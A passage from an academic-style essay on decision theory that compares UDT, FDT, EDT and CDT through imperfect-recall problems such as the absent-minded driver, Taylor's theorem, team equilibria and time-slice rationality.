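Nesov agreed that an agent that hasn't yet received a number can coordinate its future copies, since both come from it. He found it far from clear how a copy that has seen 1 could control a copy that has seen 2. He didn't have a solution from the copies' own point of view, but he expected that one must exist, because two agents with nothing in common could face the same problem without ever having had a chance to plan together.

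### The same repair for FDT

The published form of FDT has a similar weakness because it selects an output for the observation the agent has received. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* considers games in which somebody makes a deterministic clone of a player before assigning the roles. It objects that FDT updates on its assigned role, while UDT doesn't.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two clones may give up $1 so that the other receives $10, and each clone cares only about its own money. Before the toss, a policy of giving is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 to each clone. A clone that updates on learning it is the giver expects only to lose $1 by giving. An agent that knew such a game was coming would therefore want to follow UDT rather than FDT.

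The post now carries a correction, which limits the objection to the version of FDT in the main text of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the difference matters in some dilemmas with several agents but not in the ones the paper discusses. After a commenter pointed out the footnote, the post's author sketched how FDT's graph would include an extra node for the policy, with all the individual decisions depending on it. The agent would imagine changing that node and compare the ex ante value of every combination of decisions.

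Soares already knew about policy selection, since *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* had listed it as one of two recent insights in the field. cousin_it was mystified that the main version of FDT had gone back to choosing single actions.

### When separate choices are good enough

Choosing a whole policy can take an enormous amount of computation. The number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of decision points, and each extra step multiplies the decision points. With two actions and two possible observations at every step, a five-step problem has 31 decision points and about two billion policies, while a ten-step problem has 1,023 decision points and roughly 10^308 policies.

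In 2024, a LessWrong contributor called Diffractor began a series of posts on UDT1.01, an attempt at a version of UDT that a computer with limited resources could run. UDT1.01 goes back to choosing actions individually, so Diffractor needed to know when an agent can choose an action well without considering what it does at other decision points.

The easiest case is a problem whose total value is a sum with a separate term for each choice, such as f(x) + g(y) + h(z). The agent can then maximise each term separately. Dai's urn is like this, but his game with the two letters isn't. Let x be the probability that the copy told 1 chooses A, and y the probability that the copy told 2 chooses A. If they choose independently, the probability that they win is

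x(1 − y) + y(1 − x) = x + y − 2xy.

Because of the term 2xy, each copy's best choice depends on the other's. Increasing x helps if y is below one half and hurts if y is above one half, so the copy told 1 can't tell whether to raise or lower x without a belief about what the other copy will do.

Diffractor looked for a broader class of manageable problems. In what Diffractor calls a strong locally affine environment, the probability of each next observation is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of the agent's probabilities of taking each action at its various decision points. Making an action slightly more likely at one decision point then has a fixed effect on what happens at another, whatever the agent does elsewhere. This makes it possible to measure the influence of one decision point on another. With two possible actions and two possible observations, an influence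 of 0.03 means that switching the action at one point changes the probabilities of the observations at the other by three percentage points. If a problem isn't affine, the agent can still approximate it near the policy it expects to follow, much as a tangent approximates a curve.

Unfortunately, a problem can be affine in its probabilities without being affine in expected utility. Diffractor's example is the Surprise Game. An agent can accept a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if it catches the monster unprepared and 0 if the monster is ready, and the probability that the monster is ready equals p, the probability that the agent fights. The expected utility is

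0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

Each probability in the game changes linearly with p, but multiplying the chance of fighting by the chance of winning produces the p². The best value of p is one quarter, which gives the agent an expected payoff of 9/16. Even an agent with only one decision to make needs to know how likely it is to choose a given action.

Diffractor therefore proposed that an agent should keep an estimate of its own overall policy, work out which action it would be better to take slightly more often, and take that action. In the Surprise Game, an agent following this rule will fight if it thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, and play safe if it thinks it fights more than that. If the agent gets good at predicting itself, its estimate should settle at around one quarter.

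This method can get stuck at a locally optimal policy. In the choice between $10 and $20, an agent that starts out expecting its counterpart to take the $20 less than a third of the time will drift towards always taking $10. Diffractor accepted this risk but expected the method to do well in large problems, which usually offer many ways to improve a policy a little at a time.

When the value of a policy is a sum of separate terms, one chooser and many independent choosers do the same things, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which it is. In games where one choice affects the value of another, UDT1 behaves like several deciders who share a goal but have to guess what the others will do, while UDT1.1 behaves like a single decider with a plan. But in Dai's game, each of the two copies calculates the UDT1.1 plan separately, and their results agree only because the copies have the same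 code, preferences and prior, and break ties in the same way.

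## Treating each decision point as a player on a team

A game theorist would see two copies that share a goal but choose separately as two players on a team. The same description works for any agent that acts more than once. We assign a separate player to each decision point, give every player the original agent's utility function, and look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

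Treating each decision point as a separate player gives the agent form of a game. The idea goes back to the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1953, and the economist Reinhard Selten made it a standard tool in 1975. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes two other early uses. In 1956, Robert Strotz treated a person with inconsistent plans as a collection of selves, none of whom can control the later ones. In 1957, John Isbell imagined an organisation whose agents all share its interests. Each agent has instructions, and together these instructions form a strategy.

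If an agent remembers everything it has seen and done, treating its decision points as separate players doesn't change which plans are best. A plan is then optimal if no player could improve it by changing their own action when they reach their decision point. The split matters when one part of the agent lacks information that another part had. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, and it covers copies in separate rooms as well as people who forget.

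### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein imagined a man planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first intersection, he ends up in a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. If he leaves at the second, he gets home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The intersections look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He therefore has a single decision point but may face it twice.

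Suppose he can't randomise. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so in the bar he decides to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2. He wants to drop his plan even though he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein considered this a paradox.

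He can do better by tossing a weighted coin at each intersection. If he continues with probability p, the plan is worth

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he follows this plan, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so three-fifths of his arrivals are at the first. Suppose he is now at an intersection and assumes that he will stick to the plan at the other one, whatever he does here. His options are worth:

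- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The driver expects the same payoff from exiting as from continuing, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. That payoff is higher than the 4/3 he expected in the bar, because drives that pass through two intersections count twice in his beliefs. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed an odd consequence of this, which is that the driver would turn down an offer of 4/3 to give up the drive once he is on the road, though the same offer seemed fair in the bar.

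Piccione and Rubinstein called the driver at the other intersection his "twin-self". The driver has no reason to change the plan only because each twin controls one intersection. If he instead thinks the probability he chooses now will also apply at any later intersection, then with the same three-fifths belief he would want to continue with probability 1/3. Under this assumption, the only plan he would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

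Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is, and can coordinate his actions only at the planning stage. The plan that is best when he makes it in the bar is then still best on the road. They repeated this point in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*.

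Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that this was the only reasonable way to think. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why a rational driver should assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do when identical circumstances come up again. They also criticised Itzhak Gilboa for replacing the driver with two independent agents, each equally likely to act first. Gilboa's game has an equilibrium in which both agents continue with probability 2/3, and another in which one always exits and the other always continues. In the second, the agents get home if the one who continues goes first, so the equilibrium is worth 2 on average. No plan open to the real driver is worth more than 4/3, because he can't act as two people with different habits.

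### Taylor's theorem

The driver's indifference at 2/3 is an instance of a general result that Jessica Taylor proved in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). Taylor considers an agent that moves through a series of states. In each state, it receives an observation and picks an action, with no memory of earlier observations. This setting covers the absent-minded driver. It also covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent and we count the copy as another place where the agent acts.

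Take a policy π, and define two quantities:

- Q(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a once in state s and following π from then on.
- F(s) is the number of times the agent should expect to be in state s if it follows π.

An agent that sees o could be in any state that produces o. Taylor weights these states by F(s), following a rule called the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you are more likely to be in a kind of place the more often people in your position turn up there. The policy π is locally optimal if every action a that it ever takes on seeing o satisfies

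Σ F(s) × Q(s, a) ≥ Σ F(s) × Q(s, b)

for every alternative action b, where both sums run over the states in which the agent sees o. A CDT agent makes this comparison, because it imagines changing what it does here and now while the rest of its behaviour stays as it was. (Dividing both sides by the total of F(s) would turn the weights into probabilities. Taylor leaves this step out so that the condition still makes sense for observations that never occur.)

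Taylor's theorem is that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal in this sense. To prove it, take any policy and shift a small amount of probability, ε, from action b to action a whenever the agent sees o. On each visit to a state s that produces o, the agent gains ε × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] if it follows the old policy afterwards. Adding up over all the visits it expects to make, its ex ante expected utility changes by

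ε × Σ F(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] + terms in ε² and higher powers.

The higher-order terms come from runs in which the shift changes the agent's action on more than one visit, and they are negligible if ε is small enough. So if a CDT agent would prefer a to b, slightly raising the probability of a on every visit would improve the policy, which means the policy wasn't globally optimal.

The driver's case shows how this works. Continuing at the first intersection gains 4 − 3p over exiting, and continuing at the second loses 3. The expected numbers of visits are 1 and p, so the sum is

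1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p.

This equals the slope of U(p), which is zero at p = 2/3. A CDT driver considers changing one action, while the planner in the bar considers changing the rule for both intersections. For very small changes, the effect of changing the rule is the sum of the effects of changing each action separately, so the two approaches agree.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same thing for their own class of problems, as a commenter told Taylor. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, express it as an equation for any decision point that the agent sometimes reaches:

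slope of U as action a becomes more likely = expected number of visits × CDT's expected utility for a.

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. Wei Dai gave a counterexample in which exiting at the first intersection is worth 1, exiting at the second is worth 0, and continuing past both is worth 2. The driver should always continue. But if his policy is always to exit, he can be sure that he is at the first intersection. If he continued just this once, he would exit at the second and get 0, so he stays with his policy and gets 1. Dai thought this made CDT with SIA look "obviously crazy".

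The plan is worth 1 − p + 2p², which has a slope of 4p − 1. At p = 1/4 the slope is zero, so a driver who continues a quarter of the time is indifferent at every intersection and sees no reason to change. This policy is worth 7/8, less than any other, so Taylor's condition here allows the worst policy as well as the best.

### Three ways to divide the same agent

Dai's driver fails because he is, in effect, two players who can each change only their own action. We could instead treat the whole decision point as one player, who would choose a single probability p of continuing at both intersections, compare 1 − p + 2p² for every value of p, and pick p = 1.

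An EDT agent reasons this way because it takes its present choice as evidence of what it does whenever it sees the same thing. In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld worked out the beliefs that such an agent needs. These beliefs follow a version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) that divides the probability of each complete history equally among the occasions in that history when the agent might be choosing. In the original problem, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 would then put the chance of being at the first intersection at 2/3, not 3/5.

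If a history h contains n such occasions, each receives probability P(h)/n. The agent then adds up the value of the history over all n occasions, so the n cancels and leaves P(h) × U(h). Summed over all histories, this is the ex ante expected utility. Dai remarked that dividing the probabilities and then adding them back together achieves nothing, and Oesterheld agreed that it has no mathematical point. The purpose of the division is to give EDT a recognisable set of beliefs about where the agent is.

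The agent's beliefs about where it is have to match its assumption about how many decision points it controls. A CDT driver who used the SSA figure of 2/3 in the original problem would value continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he would abandon the optimal plan. The driver who ended up continuing with probability 4/9 made the opposite mistake. He used SIA's weights but assumed that he controlled more than one intersection.

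Even with the right beliefs, EDT can go wrong when there are several decision points. Consider someone who chooses left or right, forgets which they chose, and then chooses again. Choosing right twice yields 2, choosing left twice yields 1, and a mismatch yields 0. This person always knows whether they are making the first choice or the second, so there are two decision points. If they expect to choose left at one, they do best to choose left at the other. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the player may still end up with 1 however much we increase the 2.

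The three ways of dividing the agent compare as follows:

| One player for each | What a player holds fixed | Driver with payoffs 1, 0, 2 | Choosing left or right twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion (CDT with SIA) | Every other action, including actions at the same decision point | Can get stuck below 2 | Can get stuck at 1 |
| Decision point (EDT with SSA) | Choices at other decision points | Gets 2 | Can get stuck at 1 |
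| Whole policy (UDT1.1) | Nothing | Gets 2 | Gets 2 |

Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper considers a game with one player per decision point, where every player's payoff is U. It shows that the Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the policies from which an EDT agent has no reason to deviate at any decision point.

Abram Demski's post *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) suggested that UDT1, EDT with SSA and CDT with SIA are equivalent, and that UDT1.1 adds coordination. Dai replied that the three differ in how well they coordinate, with UDT1 best, EDT with SSA second and CDT with SIA worst. CDT can't coordinate even instances that see the same thing. EDT can do that, but it can't coordinate instances that see different things. UDT1 can probably handle some of those cases too, though others seem to need UDT1.1. Demski accepted this and added a correction to the post.

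Dai's "probably" matters because a UDT1 agent's advantage over an EDT agent depends on its beliefs about the links between decision points. An EDT agent could also have such beliefs if it took its choice as evidence about instances in different but symmetrical situations. Oesterheld's result excludes these links, and he noted that Vincent Conitzer had shown in 2015 that the result fails if they are included. So the ranking holds for these particular versions of the theories, and a different version of EDT might coordinate more widely but lose its guarantee of agreeing with the ex ante optimum.

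### Finding the best policy

One reason to treat the agent as a team, even though this can leave it with a bad policy, is that the best policy can be extremely hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that any polynomial can be the expected utility of some agent with imperfect recall. Finding that agent's best policy means maximizing an arbitrary polynomial, which is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-hard even if we allow a fixed margin of error. Its proofs treat a team and a single forgetful coordinator as two descriptions of the same problem.

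Policies that satisfy a CDT agent are easier to find, because they are the points where small changes bring no first-order improvement. A computer can look for one by repeatedly making small changes that improve the policy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 61 problems, some of them about testing AI systems in simulations that the systems can't tell from the real world. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy failed on all but tiny problems, while methods that search for policies satisfying a CDT agent handled much larger ones. The fastest methods, a family called regret matching, were usually orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods and found policies that were at least as good.

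How we divide an agent also affects whether a game with opponents has a stable outcome. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper, a footballer taking a penalty picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. She can score only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will cover it. If she tosses a coin for each choice, her choices differ half the time, and she would do better to choose left both times. So if we treat her as one player, the game has no Nash equilibrium.

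If a separate player makes each of the footballer's choices, the game has an equilibrium after all. When one player is tossing a coin, the other can't make a match any more likely, so neither has a reason to stop tossing coins. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved that equilibria of this kind exist in every finite game. But the footballer's equilibrium exists only because neither player can fix the problem alone, which is little reason to favor it.

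A more unified player doesn't always do better. More memory can't make the best policy worse for a player alone in a game, who can always ignore it, but it can be a disadvantage in a game against others. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) constructs two-player games in which giving one player a perfect memory leaves both players with an arbitrarily small fraction of their previous payoffs.

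### Teammates inside a predictor

Taylor's theorem applies to predictors that run exact copies of the agent, but many predictors are less accurate or work differently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigated the extent to which a CDT agent can still reach the ex ante optimal policy by thinking that it might be inside the prediction (*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*).

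They begin with a predictor in Newcomb's problem that is right 75% of the time. Before the prediction, the expected value is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both. We can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. The agent then makes one choice on heads and two on tails, one of them simulated. That averages 1.5 choices, a third of which are simulated.

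Taking one box earns the real agent an extra $1,000,000 if the choice is made in the simulation, and costs $1,000 otherwise. A CDT agent that doesn't know where it is expects to gain about $332,667 by taking one box. Multiplying that by the expected number of choices, 1.5, gives $499,000, which is exactly the gap between the two ex ante figures, as we would expect from Taylor's theorem.

The same method can handle more complicated links. Cooper and colleagues imagine a prisoner called Dorothea, whose twin Theodora will wake up twice and choose each time whether to cooperate, with no memory of the other occasion. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

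1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then with probability 5/6 did what the majority did, and otherwise did the opposite. So Dorothea can reason as if there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, and give herself a one-in-seven chance of being real.

Theodora needn't run any simulations for this to work. The six extra Dorotheas are added so that CDT's calculation gives the right answer, and it is difficult to see why Dorothea should believe that she might be one of them. Cooper and colleagues suggest a possible justification, which is that whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves. A prediction that always matches your action would then count as you just as much as an exact copy does. This is close to Soares's view that Omicron's reasoning contains an instance of your decision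 procedure, except that a CDT agent of this kind believes it is either in front of the boxes or inside the predictor and influences what happens wherever it is, while an FDT agent imagines influencing what happens in both places at once.

The approach has limits. Exact models with a fixed number of simulations exist only if the link between the agent's policy and the other party's is a suitable polynomial. If the link is only continuous, a series of models can approximate it more and more closely. If it is differentiable, suitable beliefs can be calculated directly from its slope. But a predictor might change its behaviour abruptly when the agent's probability of some action crosses a threshold. Cooper and colleagues show that in some such problems, no reasonable theory of where the agent is will let CDT endorse the ex ante optimal policy. Even when the approach succeeds, CDT may also endorse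 worse policies.

### When everyone on the team uses UDT

cousin_it has used the comparison between agents and teams in both directions. cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, began with problems involving several people and folded them into one player. The method puts everyone's choices into a single game tree, groups together the choices that people make with the same information, and looks for the policy with the highest expected utility. This solves Dai's game with two copies for the same reason that UDT1.1 does. It also avoids any need for beliefs about which choice in a group the player is making.

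Scott Garrabrant pointed out that the model depends on a hidden assumption about how the player randomises. Suppose the two copies in Dai's game were in identical situations, with no numbers to tell them apart. If each could toss its own coin, they would still win half the time. If they were deterministic programs with no outside source of randomness, both would do the same thing and always lose. Garrabrant considered it an empirical question which of these describes a given agent. cousin_it agreed that the two cases differ but didn't know which fits humans better.

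Four years later, in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, cousin_it kept the players separate. If all the players in a game have the same utility function, then everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium, and it gives them the highest expected utility they could have. UDT selects the policy with the highest shared expected utility, so no player can do better by changing their part of it, because the result would be another policy that the players could have chosen together.

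cousin_it found this attractive because it seemed to make UDT usable in real life. In its usual form, the theory can require an agent to prove detailed theorems about other people's minds. A player on a team with shared goals needs only to follow the best joint plan and ignore any later change in their beliefs. Their teammates don't have to run the same algorithm, as long as they are rational, because nobody has anything to gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma people do gain by cheating, and cousin_it left it out on purpose.

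Demski objected that a game can have several Nash equilibria, and that players deciding separately may land in a poor one. If your teammates have all settled on a worse plan, following the best one alone may make matters worse. Another commenter suggested that the argument justifies players in assuming that their teammates use UDT, but that they still have to assume it. cousin_it accepted this wording and admitted to going back and forth about the idea.

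### Ten people with one goal

A problem by the LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh shows what remains of the puzzle when the players are ordinary people. Ten people agree to take part in a game that will raise money for charity. An organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of the ten becomes a decider, and if it lands tails, nine of them do. The organiser picks the deciders at random and puts them in separate rooms, where each has to say "yea" or "nay" without knowing how many others there are. The donation depends on what they say:

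| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

Before the toss, a plan for all deciders to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550, and a plan for them to say "nay" is worth $700, so they should agree on "nay". Now suppose you learn that you are a decider. This is nine times as likely if the coin landed tails, so you should be 90% confident of tails. "Yea" now appears to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, which is more than $700. All the deciders can make the same calculation, and if they act on it, they lower the average donation by $150.

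Nobody in this story is a copy or a simulation, and nobody forgets anything. The 90% comes from an ordinary and correct application of probability theory. The mistake is in the $910 figure, which combines one person's evidence about the coin with control over what every decider says. The same mistake led the absent-minded driver to continue with probability 4/9.

There are two ways to fix this. You could assume that you control only your own answer. If you expect the others to say "nay", then "yea" is worth only $10 to the charity, because it cancels the donation whenever there are nine deciders. If you expect them to say "yea", then "nay" is worth only $70. Both plans are therefore stable, though one raises less money. You could instead assume that all the deciders will answer as you do, and take credit for only your share of the result. With nine deciders your share is a ninth, which reduces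 the weight on tails from 0.9 to 0.1. Heads and tails then have equal weight again, so "nay" is worth $700 and "yea" $550, as they were before the toss.

This answer depends on the deciders sharing a goal. Suppose instead that each decider is paid only for their own answer and keeps the money. A lone decider gets $100 for "yea" or $700 for "nay", and each of nine deciders gets $1,000 for "yea" or $700 for "nay". Before the toss, each of the ten people has a 5% chance of being the only decider and a 45% chance of being one of nine. For each person, a policy of saying "yea" therefore has an expected value of $455, compared with $350 for "nay". "Yea" is the better answer both before and after the toss, so the conflict disappears. The people, the coin and the information are unchanged, but the extra payments on tails now go to nine separate people.

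cousin_it's result depends on what the players want, not on whether they are the same person. It applies to Psy-Kosh's deciders even though they are strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares's psychological twins run the same decision function, but the result doesn't apply to them because each wants her own million dollars.

Similarity between the deciders still helps with the problem Demski raised. Even when they all want the charity to get as much as possible, "yea" and "nay" are both stable, so each decider needs a reason to expect the others to say "nay". Copies with the same code and prior have one, as in Dai's game. Strangers who can't communicate have to rely on everyone noticing that $700 is more than $550 and expecting the others to act on it.

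## The case for several agents with different interests

Psy-Kosh's deciders can agree on "nay" because they all want the charity to get as much money as possible. *You're not one you* doubts that the people in a counterfactual mugging share such a goal. The post mainly defends EDT against supporters of FDT, who object that EDT is dynamically inconsistent. It answers that no single agent has changed its mind.

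### Alice, Bob and Clare

The post uses a version of the mugging with smaller stakes. A person agrees to a fair coin toss that pays $2 on heads, but only if a nearly perfect predictor expects them to pay $1 on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. If the coin lands tails, a CDT or EDT agent keeps the dollar and an FDT agent pays it.

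Suppose the three roles belong to three people. Alice accepts the offer. On heads, Bob gets $2 if the predictor expects Clare to pay on tails. On tails, Clare decides whether to pay $1. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. If Clare would pay, the deal's expected value before the toss is $0.50 for Alice, $1 for Bob and −$0.50 for Clare. When the coin lands tails, Clare keeps her dollar, and nobody would call her irrational for doing so.

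According to the post, the person who plays alone is in the same position as these three, for the following reasons:

1. The person before the toss, the person who sees heads and the person who sees tails are distinct agents. We usually treat them as one because they are so alike and get on so well.
2. Nothing guarantees that they want the same thing. Someone who only ever cared about immediate reward, for example, would be at odds with all their later selves.
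3. Suppose each of them wants the best for the people they might still become. Before the toss, these include someone who sees heads and someone who sees tails. After tails, they include only people who saw tails.
4. The person before the toss and the person on tails are therefore maximising different averages, and it is no surprise that they disagree. The person on tails makes no mistake by refusing, just as Clare makes none.

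If the post is right, an EDT agent that binds itself in advance is taking a sensible precaution against somebody whose interests differ from its own, much as Alice would be wise to get Clare's signature before the toss. This is a reply to supporters of FDT, who find it absurd that an EDT agent will go to trouble and expense to bind itself to do what an FDT agent does without being bound.

The comparison with Clare is inexact. She expects to lose from the start, so she would never have accepted the deal, whereas the person who plays alone did accept it. If Bob and Clare had drawn lots for their roles, each would have expected to gain $0.25 and would have had a selfish reason to sign up. Clare would then look more like someone breaking an agreement if she later refused to pay. A defender of the post can answer that the person on tails didn't exist before the toss and so never agreed to anything.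 But this answer relies on a very strict form of the first premise, and the story of Alice, Bob and Clare doesn't support that premise because it starts with three people.

### Better for whom?

Supporters of FDT often argue that their agents end up richer. As Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. *You're not one you* objects that this is circular when the dispute is about who the agent is. Paying is $0.50 better for the person before the toss and $1 worse for the person on tails, so anyone who argues that payers do better on average has already sided with the person before the toss.

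The post admits that the opposite argument is no better. An EDT agent can claim that its theory gives every agent the highest expected value given all of that agent's evidence, but this standard favors whoever has the most evidence. The post criticizes FDT's supporters only because they appeal to performance more often. It concludes that "whose expected value?" is a free parameter that someone must set before a theory of rational choice can give a verdict.

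A commenter pointed out that Caspar Oesterheld had already argued, more generally, that there is no neutral way to measure how well decision theories perform. Each theory defines expected value in its own way and does best by that definition. In Newcomb's problem, for example, EDT and CDT agents can agree about who ends up with how much money and still disagree about which comparison matters. DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton similarly argue that "winning" gives very little guidance about which norms of rationality to follow. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and compares the debate to an argument over the best programming language, in which nobody has to be wrong about any fact.

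Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends judging theories by results, but wants a theory whose users succeed generally. For Greene, EDT agents getting rich in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't carry over to other problems. Testing theories on many problems makes it harder to favor one theory unfairly, but the results still depend on which problems are chosen. FDT agents would do poorly in a world full of people deciding whether to have children, as in Schwarz's example, but would do well in a world full of counterfactual muggings.

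Repetition also brings the interests of the person who pays close to those of the person who began the series. Someone who faces the $2 toss a thousand times and always pays on tails will finish about $500 ahead. After almost any tails, that person still has many tosses to come and will share in the winnings. Nesov's mugging happens once, and the person who sees tails never gets a share, so the success of payers over a long series is weak evidence about his case.

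Another way to improve a theory's record is to change what counts as the agent. One critic of FDT invented "genetic decision theory", which identifies an agent with its genes. Identical twins would then be a single agent and would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but only because of how the theory defines them. Someone replied that this definition is mistaken, since twins often make different choices and anyone who followed the theory would keep losing money by assuming otherwise. That reply is fair, and it shows that facts about whose choices go together limit how we can draw an agent's boundaries. But in the mugging, everyone can agree that the person on tails and the person in Omega's prediction would choose alike, and still disagree about whose money the person on tails should care about.

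### Rationality one moment at a time

Some philosophers also treat a person's earlier and later selves as separate subjects of rationality. Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) starts with Frank, a physicist who adopts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Physicists at a conference, meanwhile, defend at least a dozen competing views. Frank seems irrational and the other physicists don't, which suggests that a person has to be consistent with their other selves in a way that they needn't be with other people.

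Hedden thinks the difference lies in the evidence. The physicists may disagree because they presumably have different evidence, and if they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they would have to agree too. Hedden generalises this into two claims about a time-slice, meaning a person at a single moment:

- **Synchronicity:** what attitudes you ought to have now doesn't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times.
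- **Impartiality:** your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes play the same role in your reasoning as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

One of Hedden's arguments involves a teleporter that scans a woman in New York, vaporises her, and builds one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. But we can work out what each duplicate should believe just by considering her evidence, so the requirements of rationality shouldn't depend on who is identical to whom. The philosopher Sarah Moss has defended a similar approach.

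Hedden's paper deals only with belief. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies the approach to choice and uses it against UDT. It distinguishes "0-you", who decides before seeing the contents of the transparent boxes, from "1-you", who decides afterwards. DiGiovanni argues that 0-you's wishes matter to 1-you only as another agent's might. If 0-you can bind 1-you to leave the $1,000 behind, 0-you should do it, and needs no new decision theory to see why. But forming an intention doesn't bind 1-you, who has no more duty to carry it out than a stranger has to follow a social norm because someone else endorsed it.

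A defender of UDT might say that leaving the $1,000 is part of the policy that makes the most money, even from 1-you's perspective. DiGiovanni replies that the policy makes the most money only according to the prior, which represents the beliefs of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes. 1-you does know, so the defender is assuming that 1-you should still judge by the prior, which is the point in dispute.

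DiGiovanni also discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue the traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach the city. Carlsmith had observed that someone in the desert would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off their own arm if they later failed to pay, which raises the question of why they wouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni asks us to imagine that the traveller's mother meets them both in the city, where the driver demands that she burn $5 but is too frail to do anything if she refuses. She values the rescue as much as the traveller does, but it has already happened, so burning the money would achieve nothing.

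In this argument 0-you and 1-you share the same values and disagree because they have different evidence, whereas in *You're not one you* they disagree because they want different things. The two arguments support each other less than they seem to. The person on tails presumably keeps the dollar to spend later, and so already cares especially about their own future time-slices. Hedden's claims allow this because they are about what rationality requires and leave people free to care about whom they like. They would also allow someone on tails to care about the person who would have seen heads. Time-slice rationality can show that refusing to pay isn't inconsistent, but it can't show that the person ought to refuse.

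Hedden's view also has critics within philosophy. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), argues that some norms of rationality govern processes, which take time, and that Hedden's arguments don't count against these norms. If making and carrying out a plan can count as one process, someone who abandons the plan halfway might be making a mistake even though nothing looks wrong at any single moment. Hedden responded that there might be such norms for reasoning, but only if they derive from more basic norms about what to think at a given moment.

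### Preferences that change with what a person learns

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by considering what he cares about. He began by imagining a creature whose goals change completely every midnight. On Monday it wants to create beauty, and on Tuesday it wants to create joy. It isn't irrational to abandon Monday's projects on Tuesday, although on Monday it would have prevented the change if it could. Christiano thinks the choice between calling it one agent and calling it a series of agents is only a matter of words.

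Christiano thinks people are more like this creature than they realise. Suppose that at 7 a.m. there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. If one of his possible future selves has to stub his toe, at 7 he doesn't mind whether it is the one who hears the bell or the one who hears silence. At 8.01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the one who heard silence.

Christiano used a thought experiment to test the objection that his preferences haven't changed, and that he always cared about what would really happen to him and now knows more about it. He imagined that someone copies him at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell that will ring. Before the copying, he knows that both copies will be real and cares about them equally, but the copy that hears the bell soon cares almost entirely about itself. Christiano doubts that there is any fact about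 which copy is "the real me", so he isn't persuaded that he always cared about the real one and was unsure which it would be. Even a fixed preference for "the real me" has the same effect as a changing preference if the phrase comes to refer to someone different.

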